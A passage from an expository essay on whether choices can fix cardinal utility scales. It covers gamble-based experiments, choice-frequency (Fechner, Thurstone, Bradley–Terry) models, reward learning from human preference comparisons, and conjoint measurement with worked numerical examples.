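The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel thought this fell short of measurement. They made three criticisms in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), the report behind their 1957 book *Decision Making*. First, assigning numbers from points of indifference does not show that the numbers form an interval scale, and Mosteller and Nogee did not systematically check that they did. Second, almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling,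 so any pleasure in or distaste for gambling itself would distort the results. Third, the method assumed that subjects take stated probabilities at face value. One could equally assume that utility is proportional to money and use the same data to calculate distorted probabilities. The psychologist Ward Edwards had raised this problem in 1953. If both the utilities and the subject's own probabilities are unknown, the expected-utility equation has too many unknowns to solve.

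Their own experiment, at Stanford in 1954, avoided the problem by using a single event that subjects considered exactly as likely as not. Finding one took some effort, because in pilot studies most people preferred to bet on one side of a coin or on one set of numbers on a die. The solution was a special die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. Subjects proved indifferent to which syllable carried the better prize. If the event has the same weight as its opposite, that weight cancels when we compare two gambles on it. Indifference between "x or y" and "x′ or y′" then means that

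u(x) − u(x′) = u(y′) − u(y),

which is an equality between two utility gaps. The weight need not even be one half for this to hold.

Nineteen male students, hired for odd jobs at a dollar an hour, agreed to gamble with two hours' wages instead. The experimenters assigned utilities of −1 and 1 to losing 4 cents and winning 6 cents, and looked for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. They first looked for the loss that would make a gamble with even chances of that loss and a 6-cent win as good as losing 4 cents for certain. That loss has a utility of −3, and for someone who cares only about average winnings it would be 14 cents. They found each of the other three sums by offering a choice between two gambles that used the sums already found. Since a subject almost always gave the same answer to the same question, the experimenters could only bracket each sum, usually to within a few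 cents.

For the first subject listed in the report, a win of 11 or 12 cents had a utility of 3. Going from a 6-cent win to this amount therefore added as much utility as going from a 4-cent loss to a 6-cent win, though it covered about half as much money.

The experimenters then tested whether the six sums were equally spaced in utility. If they were, the subject should be indifferent between various pairs of gambles that had not been used to find the sums. Fifteen of the nineteen subjects passed all the checks. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. For twelve of the fifteen who passed, utility did not rise in a straight line with money, so maximising average winnings would not explain the results. When the experimenters measured eight subjects again, days or weeks later, seven gave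 substantially the same answers.

This is better evidence for an interval scale than Mosteller and Nogee had, though it has limitations. For a third of the subjects, the experimenters adjusted the first loss until one of the checks came out right, which left only three checks as real tests. Some brackets were also wide, which made those tests easier to pass. For one subject, the win with a utility of 5 could lie anywhere between 10 and 23 cents. According to Moscati, Luce and Raiffa admired the experiment's elegance but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory, where the stakes are higher.

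Davidson and colleagues also used seven of the measured curves to estimate how much weight people give to a one-in-four chance. Five subjects gave consistent results, and four of them gave it a weight below one quarter. The midpoints of the five estimates averaged 0.206. The sample is tiny, but an effect this large matters for any method that assumes people weight chances at their true probabilities. When the true chance is one in four, Mosteller and Nogee's calculation would give a prize a utility of 3, but if the subject treats the chance as 0.206, the correct figure is about 3.9.

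### When the scale depends on the question

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence axiom with pairs of choices that many people make in a way no set of utilities can explain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a simple version in 1979, using hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. In the first choice, 80 per cent of respondents chose a certain 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In the second, 65 per cent chose a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

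Each option in the second pair amounts to a 25 per cent chance of the corresponding option in the first, and otherwise nothing, because the chances of winning have all been divided by four. By independence, anyone who prefers the sure 3,000 in the first pair must also prefer the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 in the second.

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0 and winning 4,000 a utility of 1. The majority's first choice then puts the utility of 3,000 above 0.8, but their second puts it below 0.8, since 0.25 × u(3,000) must be less than 0.20. For a person who makes both choices, an experimenter who always offers a sure option will get a different scale from one who always offers two gambles, even if both follow their procedures correctly. Davidson and colleagues left out the checks that involved sure options, so their subjects' success does not show that they would have avoided this inconsistency.

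One explanation is probability weighting, the idea that people respond to a transformed version of each probability. Suppose someone gives weights of 0.60, 0.29 and 0.26 to chances of 80, 25 and 20 per cent, and that 3,000 has a utility of 0.75. The sure 3,000 is then worth 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the first gamble. In the second pair, the chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29 × 0.75, or about 0.22, compared with 0.26 for the chance of 4,000. A single utility for 3,000 now fits both choices. The choices still fix a scale, but only given a theory of how people weigh probabilities, and a different theory would give 3,000 a different utility. Davidson and colleagues reduce this dependence by using one evenly weighted event, but this limits them to gambles of one kind.

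Some defenders of the axioms answer that the axioms describe how a rational person should choose. Moscati notes that Jacob Marschak made this argument in 1951. On that view, the usual pair of answers contains a mistake. But the axioms don't show which answer is mistaken, so an analyst who wants the person's true utilities still has to decide whether the utility of 3,000 is above or below 0.8.

### Safe and risky actions in reward learning

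The gap between outcomes and gambles also appears in reward learning. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with two actions. The safe action always earns a reward of 0. The risky action earns a positive reward r with probability one half and −10 otherwise. A rater sees the outcomes of two episodes and always prefers the one with the higher reward.

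The rater prefers a win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to a loss, whatever r is. If r is 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If r is 9, it earns −0.5 on average and the agent should choose the safe action. Both values produce identical comparisons, so the agent cannot learn which action to take, even from unlimited error-free data.

Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge decisions instead of results. They measure decisions by regret, which is how far an agent's actions fall short of the best available ones in expected reward. When r is 11, the risky action has no regret even if it ends in a loss, so a rater who judges by regret prefers it to the safe action. When r is 9, the same rater prefers the safe action. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, with or without noise, always determine which policies are optimal.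 They describe such judgements as preferences over lotteries, which can be used to learn a cardinal utility function.

In the example, though, error-free regret comparisons show only whether r is above or below 10, so values of 11 and 1,000 would produce the same answers. Finding r requires varying the odds, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction. If the risky action wins with probability p, it is exactly as good as the safe one when p × r = 10 × (1 − p). A rater who is indifferent at a probability of about 0.48 reveals that r is 11, and one who is indifferent at about 0.53 reveals that it is 9. Skalse and colleagues, in their analysis of what reward data can determine, let raters compare probability distributions over whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent passes through. The theorem applies to these comparisons, with trajectories as the outcomes. If the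 rater ranks the distributions by expected total reward and the choice of distributions is rich enough, the answers determine each trajectory's total reward up to a positive affine transformation.

Raters for language models usually compare two finished responses. These are sure outcomes, so the comparisons can't fix a scale in this way unless someone changes the question. A developer could ask whether answer B is better than a gamble between answers A and C, or, as Whitfill and Slocum consider, which of two whole models is better. Either way, raters would have to judge a gamble by its odds rather than its result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by decisions or by results, and that training and interface design influence which they do. In their study, regret predicted raters' preferences better than summed reward did, but the raters were watching a delivery game in which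 nothing depended on chance.

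## The case that choice frequencies measure utility differences

When people face the same pair of options more than once, they don't always choose the same one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory leaves this out, and Mosteller and Nogee used it only to locate points of indifference. On the third position, how often people choose one option over another measures the utility difference between the two. If people choose answer B over answer A 88 times in 100 and answer C over answer B 73 times in 100, the improvement from A to B is larger than the improvement from B to C, and we can establish this without asking anyone to judge a gamble. People rely on this idea whenever they treat the scores of a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula as magnitudes.

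### From weights to handwriting

The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, whose *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860) set out to measure sensations. Suppose a person lifting weights recognises 103 grams as heavier than 100 grams three times out of four, and 206 grams as heavier than 200 grams just as often. Because the person notices the 3-gram and 6-gram differences equally often, we count them as equal steps in sensation. If equal ratios of weight always make equal steps, sensation grows with the logarithm of weight, which is Fechner's law.

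Critics have often accused Fechner of deriving the law by faulty reasoning about just-noticeable differences. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, reply that neither of Fechner's two derivations uses them. They find Fechner's lasting contribution in the idea of adding up sensitivities. The sensitivity at a stimulus x is the rate at which the chance of judging another stimulus greater rises as that stimulus increases from x. If a single link function F turns gaps in sensation u into these chances, the sensitivity at x is F′(0) × u′(x), where the primes denote rates of change. Adding up the sensitivities from a to b then gives

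F′(0) × [u(b) − u(a)].

The factor F′(0) is the same wherever we start, so the sums give the relative sizes of the gaps even if we know nothing else about F.

Later psychologists summed up the approach in the adage "equally often noticed differences are equal", with the proviso "unless noticed always or never". The proviso is necessary because people always notice that 200 grams is heavier than 100, and that 300 grams is heavier than 100, although the second difference is larger.

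Fechner's sums require a physical scale, such as grams, along which to add. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone removed that requirement in 1927. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* applies the method to the excellence of handwriting, which has no physical unit. Each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next around its most common value, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time. If the fluctuations are independent and follow normal curves with standard deviations σ(a) and σ(b), then

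P(a,b) = Φ( [u(a) − u(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where u is the most common impression and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This explains why a frequency might measure a gap at all. A small gap often disappears in the fluctuations, while a large one usually survives them.

It also shows when the adage fails. With a gap of 1 and both standard deviations equal to 1, observers prefer the better specimen 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, they prefer it only 59 per cent of the time. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, concluded that the adage holds only when all the specimens have the same spread, which he called the discriminal dispersion. He thought this was safe to assume for weights in identical cylinders but unlikely for specimens of English composition. *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, a later article, likewise accepts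 the adage for many simple series of stimuli but rejects it for stimuli that differ in ambiguity.

### The conditions on the frequencies

The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak brought the adage into utility theory. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call u a utility function if, for any four options,

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

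The Fechner model assumes that the same increasing link function converts every utility difference into a choice probability, but it does not specify the function.

People always choose 6 cents over 5 cents and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so without the proviso the definition would make the two utility differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak call intuitively absurd. They therefore assume that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes pairs like these. They considered building the proviso into the definition instead, but did not attempt the revised proof.

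Many possible sets of frequencies do not fit the Fechner model with any utilities. If u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d), then moving two terms across the inequality shows that u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d). The frequencies must therefore satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition:

if P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d), then P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d).

We can picture two routes of equal length from d up to a, one through b and the other through c. If the stretch from b to a is at least as long as the stretch from d to c, then the stretch from d to b is no longer than the stretch from c to a.

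The condition involves only observable frequencies, so an experimenter can test it without estimating any utilities. Most experiments test weaker consequences that involve three options. Suppose people choose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose a over c at least half the time too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose a over c at least as often as they make either of the other two choices. In the example of the three answers, people choose B over A 88 times in 100 and C over B 73 times, so the strong condition requires them to choose C over A at least 88 times, and they do so 95 times.

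Strong transitivity follows from the quadruple condition. If P(a,b) is at least one half, it is at least P(c,c), which is one half by convention, so P(a,c) must be at least P(b,c). But strong transitivity does not imply the quadruple condition. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, gives a counterexample in which the probability of choosing the better option rises with the utility gap until it reaches 75 per cent and then stays there. If three options have utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.25, the chooser picks the first over the second 55 per cent of the time, and picks each of them over the third 75 per cent of the time. Strong transitivity holds, but comparisons with the third option imply that the first two are equally good, whereas the direct comparison shows that they are not. A rater who clicks at random on half of all comparisons would produce such a ceiling, and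 once the frequencies reach it, they no longer distinguish larger gaps from smaller ones.

The quadruple condition is necessary for the Fechner model but not sufficient. The set of options must also be rich enough. Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) states this requirement as a condition now known as solvability. If people choose b over a with probability at least q, and c over a with probability at most q, there must be an option d that they choose over a with probability exactly q. When the options are answers to a prompt, this means there are no jumps in quality between them. Debreu proved that the two conditions together guarantee a utility function that fits the Fechner model.

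Davidson and Marschak proved a similar theorem from slightly different assumptions about how rich the set of options is. The most important is that any two options a and b have a stochastic midpoint, an option m for which P(a,m) = P(m,b). They also assume that a finite number of equal steps, however small, leads from any option to any other. Their proof converts choice frequencies into comparisons of utility gaps, then applies the axioms for such comparisons from Suppes and Winet's 1955 paper, *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*.

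### Building the scale from midpoints

Midpoints can be used to construct a utility scale, as gambles are in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. Suppose answer A has a utility of 0 and answer C has a utility of 1. If people choose an answer M over A exactly as often as they choose C over M, then M has a utility of one half, because equal frequencies mean equal utility gaps. The midpoint between A and M has a utility of one quarter, and the midpoint between M and C has a utility of three quarters. Halving every interval in this way, ten times in all, gives markers 1/1,024 apart. Any other answer of intermediate quality falls between two neighbouring markers, and majority choices alone show which two. The quadruple condition ensures that the markers are consistent, so that M, for example, is also the midpoint between the answers at one quarter and three quarters.

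The construction uses only whether two frequencies are equal, not how large they are, so the link function can remain unspecified. Suppose that people choose C over A 95 times in 100. If they choose M over A 82 times in 100, and C over M just as often, the results agree with the logistic curve, which predicts a little over 81. If both figures were 90, the logistic curve would be wrong, but M would still be the midpoint. Once the scale is complete, an analyst can plot the frequencies against the utility gaps and read off the link function.

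The midpoints also show why the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Let v be another utility function that fits the same frequencies. We can rescale v so that it gives A and C the values 0 and 1. Since v must also assign equal gaps to equal frequencies, it gives M a value of one half, and it agrees with u at every other marker. It must agree between the markers as well, because both functions put the answers in the same order and the markers can be as close together as we like. The only freedom was in the rescaling. Squaring the utilities, which majority verdicts cannot rule out, would now fail, because it moves M to one quarter and makes two equally frequent choices correspond to gaps of one quarter and three quarters. (As with the Bradley–Terry strengths, the exponentials of the utilities fit equally well if we compare ratios instead of differences.)

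An ordinalist could object that this establishes only a convenient way of summarising frequencies, and as far as the mathematics goes, that is correct. To conclude that equal gaps in u are equally large improvements, we also need something like Thurstone's account of how the choices arise, in which the fluctuations are the same size for every option.

### What a known link adds

Finding midpoints requires exact frequencies and an almost unlimited supply of options, but if we know the link function, we can measure a utility gap from a single pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the log-odds of the choice, so a frequency of 73 per cent means a gap of about 1, whether or not any other options exist. Only the zero point of the scale remains arbitrary.

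The unit is the spread of the noise. Thurstone had proposed the same solution in *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, which takes the discriminal dispersion of one of the stimuli as the natural unit.

Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons between fragments of an agent's behaviour determine the reward for every step that can occur in the environment, provided that raters choose with logistic noise (which they call Boltzmann noise). Under this noise, the log-odds of preferring one fragment to another equal the difference in total reward multiplied by a sensitivity beta. Fragments can have any length, including zero, and an empty fragment has a reward of 0. If a rater with a sensitivity of 1 prefers a single step to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, the step has a reward of 1, so the comparisons fix even the zero point of the scale.

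Without the noise, this cardinal information disappears. In every environment, an error-free rater gives the same answers if all rewards are multiplied by a positive number. In some environments, the answers also stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero.

The result is weaker if raters see only complete trajectories, because adding the same amount to the total reward of every trajectory then leaves all the frequencies unchanged, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The theorem also assumes that beta is known. If it isn't, the scale again has no fixed unit.

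### How much a few options leave open

Debreu's theorem assumes a continuum of options, whereas a prompt in a preference dataset usually comes with only a few responses. Davidson and Marschak work out the case of three options for which

P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b) ≥ P(b,c) ≥ 1/2.

We can set u(c) = 0 and u(a) = 1. The Fechner model then requires

1 ≥ 1 − u(b) ≥ u(b) ≥ 0,

so b may lie anywhere from 0 to one half. The improvement from b to a is at least as large as the improvement from c to b, but it could be the same size, ten times as large or a thousand times as large. With three options, strong stochastic transitivity is enough to guarantee that some utilities fit, and usually a whole range of them does.

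In the example of the three answers, the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, so B lies between one half and 1 when A is at 0 and C at 1. The logistic curve puts B at two-thirds, but all the precision beyond "at least half" comes from assuming that curve. Adding answers narrows the range. If a fourth answer, M, is midway between A and C, and people choose C over B more often than they choose B over M, then B must lie below three quarters, which halves the range. Each comparison between two frequencies gives an inequality between two gaps. The number of inequalities grows much faster than the number of utilities, so each utility is soon confined to a narrow range if the frequencies are accurate and the options are well spread.

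Davidson and Marschak mention one finite case in which utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, just as they are with a continuum of options. The options must be equally spaced, so that people choose between neighbours with the same frequency all along the scale, but someone has to find options like this.

### An experiment with three dice

To test whether people's choices meet the conditions, Davidson and Marschak recruited 17 students from an elementary logic class at Stanford. If they had offered each student the same pair of wagers many times and counted the choices, nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1, values that the theory excludes. In a pilot study, subjects had almost always given the same answer when a pair came up again, although the wagers had the same average payoff. The experimenters suspected that the subjects remembered their earlier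 choices, even when other offers came in between and the wagers appeared in reverse order.

They therefore never repeated a pair, and tested transitivity with sets of three related choices. Each student made 319 choices over three sessions, including 15 to learn the procedure and check that the dice seemed fair. The students started with $2. They did not know in advance which choices would be played for money. After 107 of them, they rolled a die marked with nonsense syllables and won or lost the amount at stake.

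In one kind of test, the three cards in a set paired three wagers in every possible way. The wagers might be an even chance of winning or losing 17 cents, an even chance of winning 8 or losing 12, and an even chance of winning 2 or losing 5. A student who chose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first completed a cycle. Each student received 76 such sets.

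Another 76 sets tested the transitivity of utility gaps. One card offered an even chance of losing 6 cents or winning 24 against an even chance of winning 5 or 13. A student who maximises expected utility and takes the first wager shows that the step from 13 to 24 cents is worth more to them than the step from −6 to 5. A second card compared the step from 13 to 24 with the step from 31 to 38, and a third compared the step from 31 to 38 with the step from −6 to 5. The three answers could again form a cycle.

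Noisy choices will sometimes produce a cycle, so a single cycle does not refute the theory, and the test depends on how many occur. Three cards allow eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so a student who chose at random would complete 19 cycles in 76 sets on average. To get predictions for the other hypotheses, Davidson and Marschak assumed that all choice probabilities compatible with each form of transitivity were equally likely.

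| Hypothesis or result | Cycles in 76 sets |
|---|---|
| Choice at random | 19 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 14.25 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 10.45 |
| Students' average, wagers | 7.88 |
| Students' average, utility gaps | 8.12 |

(The discussion of the results gives the students' averages as 10.4 and 10.7 and compares them with 10.45. But 10.4 and 10.7 are percentages of sets, and the matching prediction is 13.75 per cent.)

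Fifteen of the 17 students met the experimenters' criterion for strong transitivity in each test, though not the same fifteen. The chance of misclassifying any one student was about 10 per cent. Transitivity also predicted individual choices well. When a student's answers to two cards made a cycle possible, the student avoided completing it on the remaining card 81.6 per cent of the time. Predicting that the student would choose the wager with the higher average payoff was right in 72.2 per cent of these cases, and predicting from the student's usual taste for wide or narrow wagers was right in 69.0 per cent.

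These results show that the students were not choosing at random, but they are much weaker evidence that frequencies measure utility gaps. A student who ranked all the wagers and never made an error would complete no cycles and so pass the test, while revealing only that ranking. The students completed fewer cycles than strong transitivity predicted, which suggests that their choices had little noise. Like the gamble method, the tests of utility gaps compare those gaps using expected utility rather than choice frequencies. Because each pair appeared only once, the experiment could not check the quadruple condition, which compares one pair's frequency with another's.

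In sets where no card offered wagers more than half a cent apart in average payoff, 20.3 per cent of the answers formed cycles, compared with 9.3 per cent in the other sets. So inconsistency was more common when the options were close in value, at least in money terms. But the proportion of cycles also fell with each session, from 13.4 to 10.5 to 7.4 per cent, although no card came up twice. Davidson and Marschak suggest that the students were learning to choose transitively. If the students' choices were becoming less noisy, the unit of any scale based on that noise was changing too.

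The pilot study raises a further difficulty, because if one person gives the same answer every time, an experimenter can get intermediate frequencies only by asking many people, as with the hundred raters. Their votes then combine each rater's inconsistency with disagreement between raters. For example, 88 votes out of 100 might come from a hundred people who waver, or from 88 who are certain of one answer and 12 who are certain of the other.

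### Evidence against a common link

Pan (2022), in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, tested the model with repeated choices between pairs of risky prospects. The results refuted the Fechner hypothesis that people choose a prospect more often the more strongly they prefer it to the alternative. They were compatible with a weaker hypothesis, that choice probabilities are a scalable function of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Scalable means P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)), where F rises with the utility of a and falls with the utility of b but need not depend on the difference between them.

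Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a case that shows how much is lost. When the better option has a utility of x and the worse one a utility of y, people choose the better one with probability

1/2 + x²(x − y)/2.

People are more decisive about a given utility gap when the options are good. Suppose four options have utilities of 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, and people choose the first over the second, and the third over the fourth, 56 per cent of the time. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps, people would choose the first over the third as often as the second over the fourth, but the figures are 75 and 83 per cent. This violates the quadruple condition, so no other assignment of utilities would make the Fechner model fit these frequencies. The frequencies still rank all four options correctly.

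Pan's finding is informative partly because most tests with gambles don't show whether the noise or the utility theory is at fault. Suppose two gambles share a one-in-two chance of the same prize. If people maximise expected utility, replacing that prize with another in both gambles leaves the utility gap unchanged, so under the Fechner model people should choose each gamble as often as before. Loomes and Sugden found in 1998 that they don't. As Ryan points out, that result rejects the combination of expected utility and Fechnerian noise, and economists disagree about which one to give up. Ryan derives a separate test of the noise. If people maximise expected utility, an even-chance gamble between two options must be their stochastic midpoint, so people should choose the better option over the gamble as often as they choose the gamble over the worse option.

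Some evidence favours keeping expected utility and paying more attention to noise. In a 2007 experiment that Ryan describes, Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 subjects the same 28 choices on three consecutive days. Most violations of the independence axiom came from subjects who had also changed their answers to the same question between days. But this shows only that noise matters, and other experiments count against expected utility.

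The Fechner model works especially badly for options that are alike except that one is plainly better. Ryan calls this a major limitation, since people rarely choose an option when they can see that another is better in every respect. For example, if someone corrects a single spelling mistake in answer B, 99 raters in 100 might choose the corrected version over the original, while answer C's share of the votes against B falls only from 73 to 72 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correction is then worth 0.05 judging by the comparisons with C, but 4.6 judging by the direct comparison. The old proviso does not help, because no option here is always or never chosen. Strong transitivity also fails, because C beats the corrected answer more often than not and the corrected answer beats the original 99 per cent of the time, so C should beat the original at least 99 per cent of the time,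 rather than 73.

The example does satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires only that C beat the original at least 72 per cent of the time, the lower of the other two rates. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, collect examples from economics, psychology and biology that violate the strong condition but satisfy the moderate one. Their model fits them all by dividing the utility gap by a measure of how different the two options are. In this model, a lopsided vote can mean that one answer is much better, or only that the two answers are easy to compare.

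## The case that trade-offs between attributes fix a scale

The fourth position is that a ranking of sure options can fix an interval scale without gambles or errors in choice. The options must have at least two parts, and the parts must contribute separately to their value. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to methods for decisions with several criteria, gives the example of a consultant looking for an office. The consultant would accept a commute five minutes longer if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 per cent. Starting from 78 per cent, the same five minutes would require a rise to 88. Both rises make up for the same loss, so it is natural to count them as equal in value, although one is 8 percentage points and the other is 10.

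The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the theory in 1964 and called it conjoint measurement. It answers an old doubt about measurement in psychology. We can measure a length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end, but we can't combine two patients' pains this way. Conjoint measurement instead uses a step on one attribute as the unit for measuring steps on another.

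### A measuring rod made of salary

Suppose a person ranks jobs that differ only in salary, s, and days of holiday, d. We look for functions f and g such that

(s, d) ≽ (s′, d′) exactly when f(s) + g(d) ≥ f(s′) + g(d′).

We use $40,000 with 10 days as the reference job and set f($40,000) and g(10) to 0. The step from $40,000 to $44,000 is the unit, so f($44,000) is 1.

We first ask how many days of holiday would make a $40,000 job as good as a $44,000 job with 10 days. If the answer is 14, going from 10 to 14 days is worth as much as going from $40,000 to $44,000, and g(14) is 1. Next we ask how many days at $40,000 would match $44,000 with 14 days. If the answer is 19, then g(19) is 2. We then ask the same question starting from 19 days, and if the answer is 25, g(25) is 3. These levels, equally spaced in value, form a standard sequence.

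We can then measure salaries using the step from 10 to 14 days as the unit. If $44,000 with 14 days is as good as $49,000 with 10, then f($49,000) is 2. If $49,000 with 14 days is as good as $55,000 with 10, then f($55,000) is 3.

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $40,000 | $44,000 | $49,000 | $55,000 |
| Days of holiday | 10 | 14 | 19 | 25 |

The person has said only which jobs are equally good, but the answers imply that going from 10 to 19 days is worth twice as much as going from $40,000 to $44,000. We can place the levels in between by starting again with a smaller step.

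We can also test the table on a comparison that we did not use to build it. A salary of $49,000 with 14 days and a salary of $44,000 with 19 days both total 3, so the person should find them equally good. If the person prefers one, no functions f and g fit the ranking.

### Conditions on the ranking

Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, sets out Luce and Tukey's axioms. The ranking must be complete and transitive, as in the theory of gambles. The other conditions concern levels a, b and c of one attribute and x, y and z of the other:

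- Independence: if (a, x) ≽ (b, x) for one level x, the same holds for every other level of that attribute.
- Double cancellation: if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).
- Solvability: for any option, and any level of one attribute, some level of the other produces an equally good option.
- The Archimedean condition: equal steps, however small, eventually pass any level.

Double cancellation and solvability imply independence, so Johnston doesn't list it as a separate axiom. Independence fails when the parts interact strongly enough to reverse a preference. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Similarly, clear writing might improve a correct answer but make a wrong one worse, because more readers would believe it.

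Double cancellation follows from additivity. If we write the first two comparisons as sums and add them, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third comparison. Independence alone does not guarantee this, as Bouyssou and Pirlot show with a ranking of nine options. Here it is as a ranking of jobs, with 1 as the best:

| | Long holiday | Medium holiday | Short holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
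| High salary | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Middle salary | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low salary | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The person always prefers more pay and more holiday, so independence holds. They rank low pay with a medium holiday above middle pay with a short one, and middle pay with a long holiday above high pay with a medium one. If the utilities of pay and holiday were additive, these two comparisons would imply that low pay with a long holiday beats high pay with a short one. The person ranks those two the other way round, so no utilities for the three salaries and three holidays can add up to this ranking.

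Solvability is the most demanding condition in practice. For a job paying $5,000 to match a better-paid one, it might require more days of holiday than there are in a year. Bouyssou and Pirlot therefore use a weaker version, which requires an exact match only when one available level is too low and another too high. Under this version, a firm weighing profit against reputation doesn't have to name a profit that would persuade it to sell cocaine. But even the weaker version excludes someone who always takes the higher salary and considers holidays only to break ties. That person makes no trade-offs, so the construction of the scale cannot begin.

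If the conditions hold, f and g are almost unique. Let f* and g* be another pair of functions whose sums produce the same ranking. The same indifferences force f* to rise by equal amounts along the sequence of salaries, and g* to rise by that same amount along the sequence of holidays. Finer sequences extend this to the levels in between, so

f* = αf + β₁ and g* = αg + β₂,

where α is positive. The two functions are interval scales with a common unit and separate zeros. We can compare a step in salary with a step in holidays, but we cannot say whether a salary of $40,000 contributes more than 10 days of holiday. Nor, Bouyssou and Pirlot insist, does it make sense to ask whether salary is "more important" than holidays, because the answer depends on which steps we compare.

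### Debreu's hexagon

Debreu proved a version of the result before Luce and Tukey. His paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983, first published in 1960) turns the problem into one about curves in a plane. Each job is a point, with salary on the horizontal axis and holidays on the vertical. Vertical lines join jobs with equal salary, horizontal lines join jobs with equal holidays, and indifference curves join jobs that are equally good. If we can stretch the axes until each of these three families becomes a set of parallel straight lines, the stretched axes are f and g.

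Debreu used a theorem from geometry to show when this is possible. One curve from each of the three families passes through the job with $44,000 and 14 days. A route starts at the job with $44,000 and 10 days and follows curves from the three families, turning whenever it meets one of the curves through the first job. The route passes through six jobs and should end where it began, forming a hexagon. It does so if $44,000 with 19 days is as good as $49,000 with 14 days, as predicted from the table. Wakker (1991) explains in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures* that Debreu needed the hexagon only for two attributes. With three or more that matter, the main requirement is independence, which must then hold for groups of attributes as well as single ones.

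The same theorem covers gambles and choice frequencies. An even-chance gamble is a pair of prizes, one for heads and one for tails, and its expected utility is half the utility of one plus half the utility of the other. Davidson, Suppes and Siegel were building a standard sequence when they used their die to look for sums of money equally spaced in utility.

For choice frequencies, the two parts are an answer and its rival. The Fechner model orders these pairs by utility gap, so

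P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) + [−u(b)] ≥ u(c) + [−u(d)].

This is the additive rule with f = u and g = −u. The link function disappears because it is increasing and so does not affect the order of the pairs. The quadruple condition has the same role as the cancellation conditions, and independence requires that if one answer does better than another against one rival, it does better against every rival. The earlier example of a corrected spelling mistake violates independence, because the corrected answer does better than C against the uncorrected answer but worse than C against an answer exactly like C.

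Debreu's theorem shows when trade-offs, gambles and choice frequencies each yield a scale, but it does not imply that all three yield the same scale for one person.

### Sums and products

Every sum can be rewritten as a product. Suppose we replace the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the table of salaries and holidays with 1, 2, 4 and 8, and multiply the two parts instead of adding them. A job with $44,000 and 14 days then scores 2 × 2 = 4, and one with $40,000 and 19 days scores 1 × 4 = 4, so they are still equally good. The ranking of all the other jobs also stays the same. But the steps between successive values, which were equal, are now 1, 2 and 4.

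The two rules also differ on whether the value of extra holiday depends on salary. Under the additive rule, going from 10 to 14 days adds 1 to the value of a job at either $40,000 or $44,000. Under the product rule, it adds 1 at the lower salary and 2 at the higher. No choice between jobs can show which rule is right, because both predict the same choices.

The utility of Hicks's shopper was a product of this kind, and its logarithm is a sum, so anyone who uses the additive form to prove that the marginal utility of bread diminishes assumes the conclusion. Additivity is still a substantive hypothesis, because many rankings, including the one of nine jobs, fit neither a sum nor a product of this kind.

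Physicists have the same freedom. Classical physics conventionally uses products, as when mass equals density times volume, but taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory sum (Luce and Narens 1983). The choice does no harm in physics because all physicists use the same convention. But someone who reads equal steps on a utility scale as equally large improvements in a person's welfare needs a reason to think that the parts of that welfare really add.

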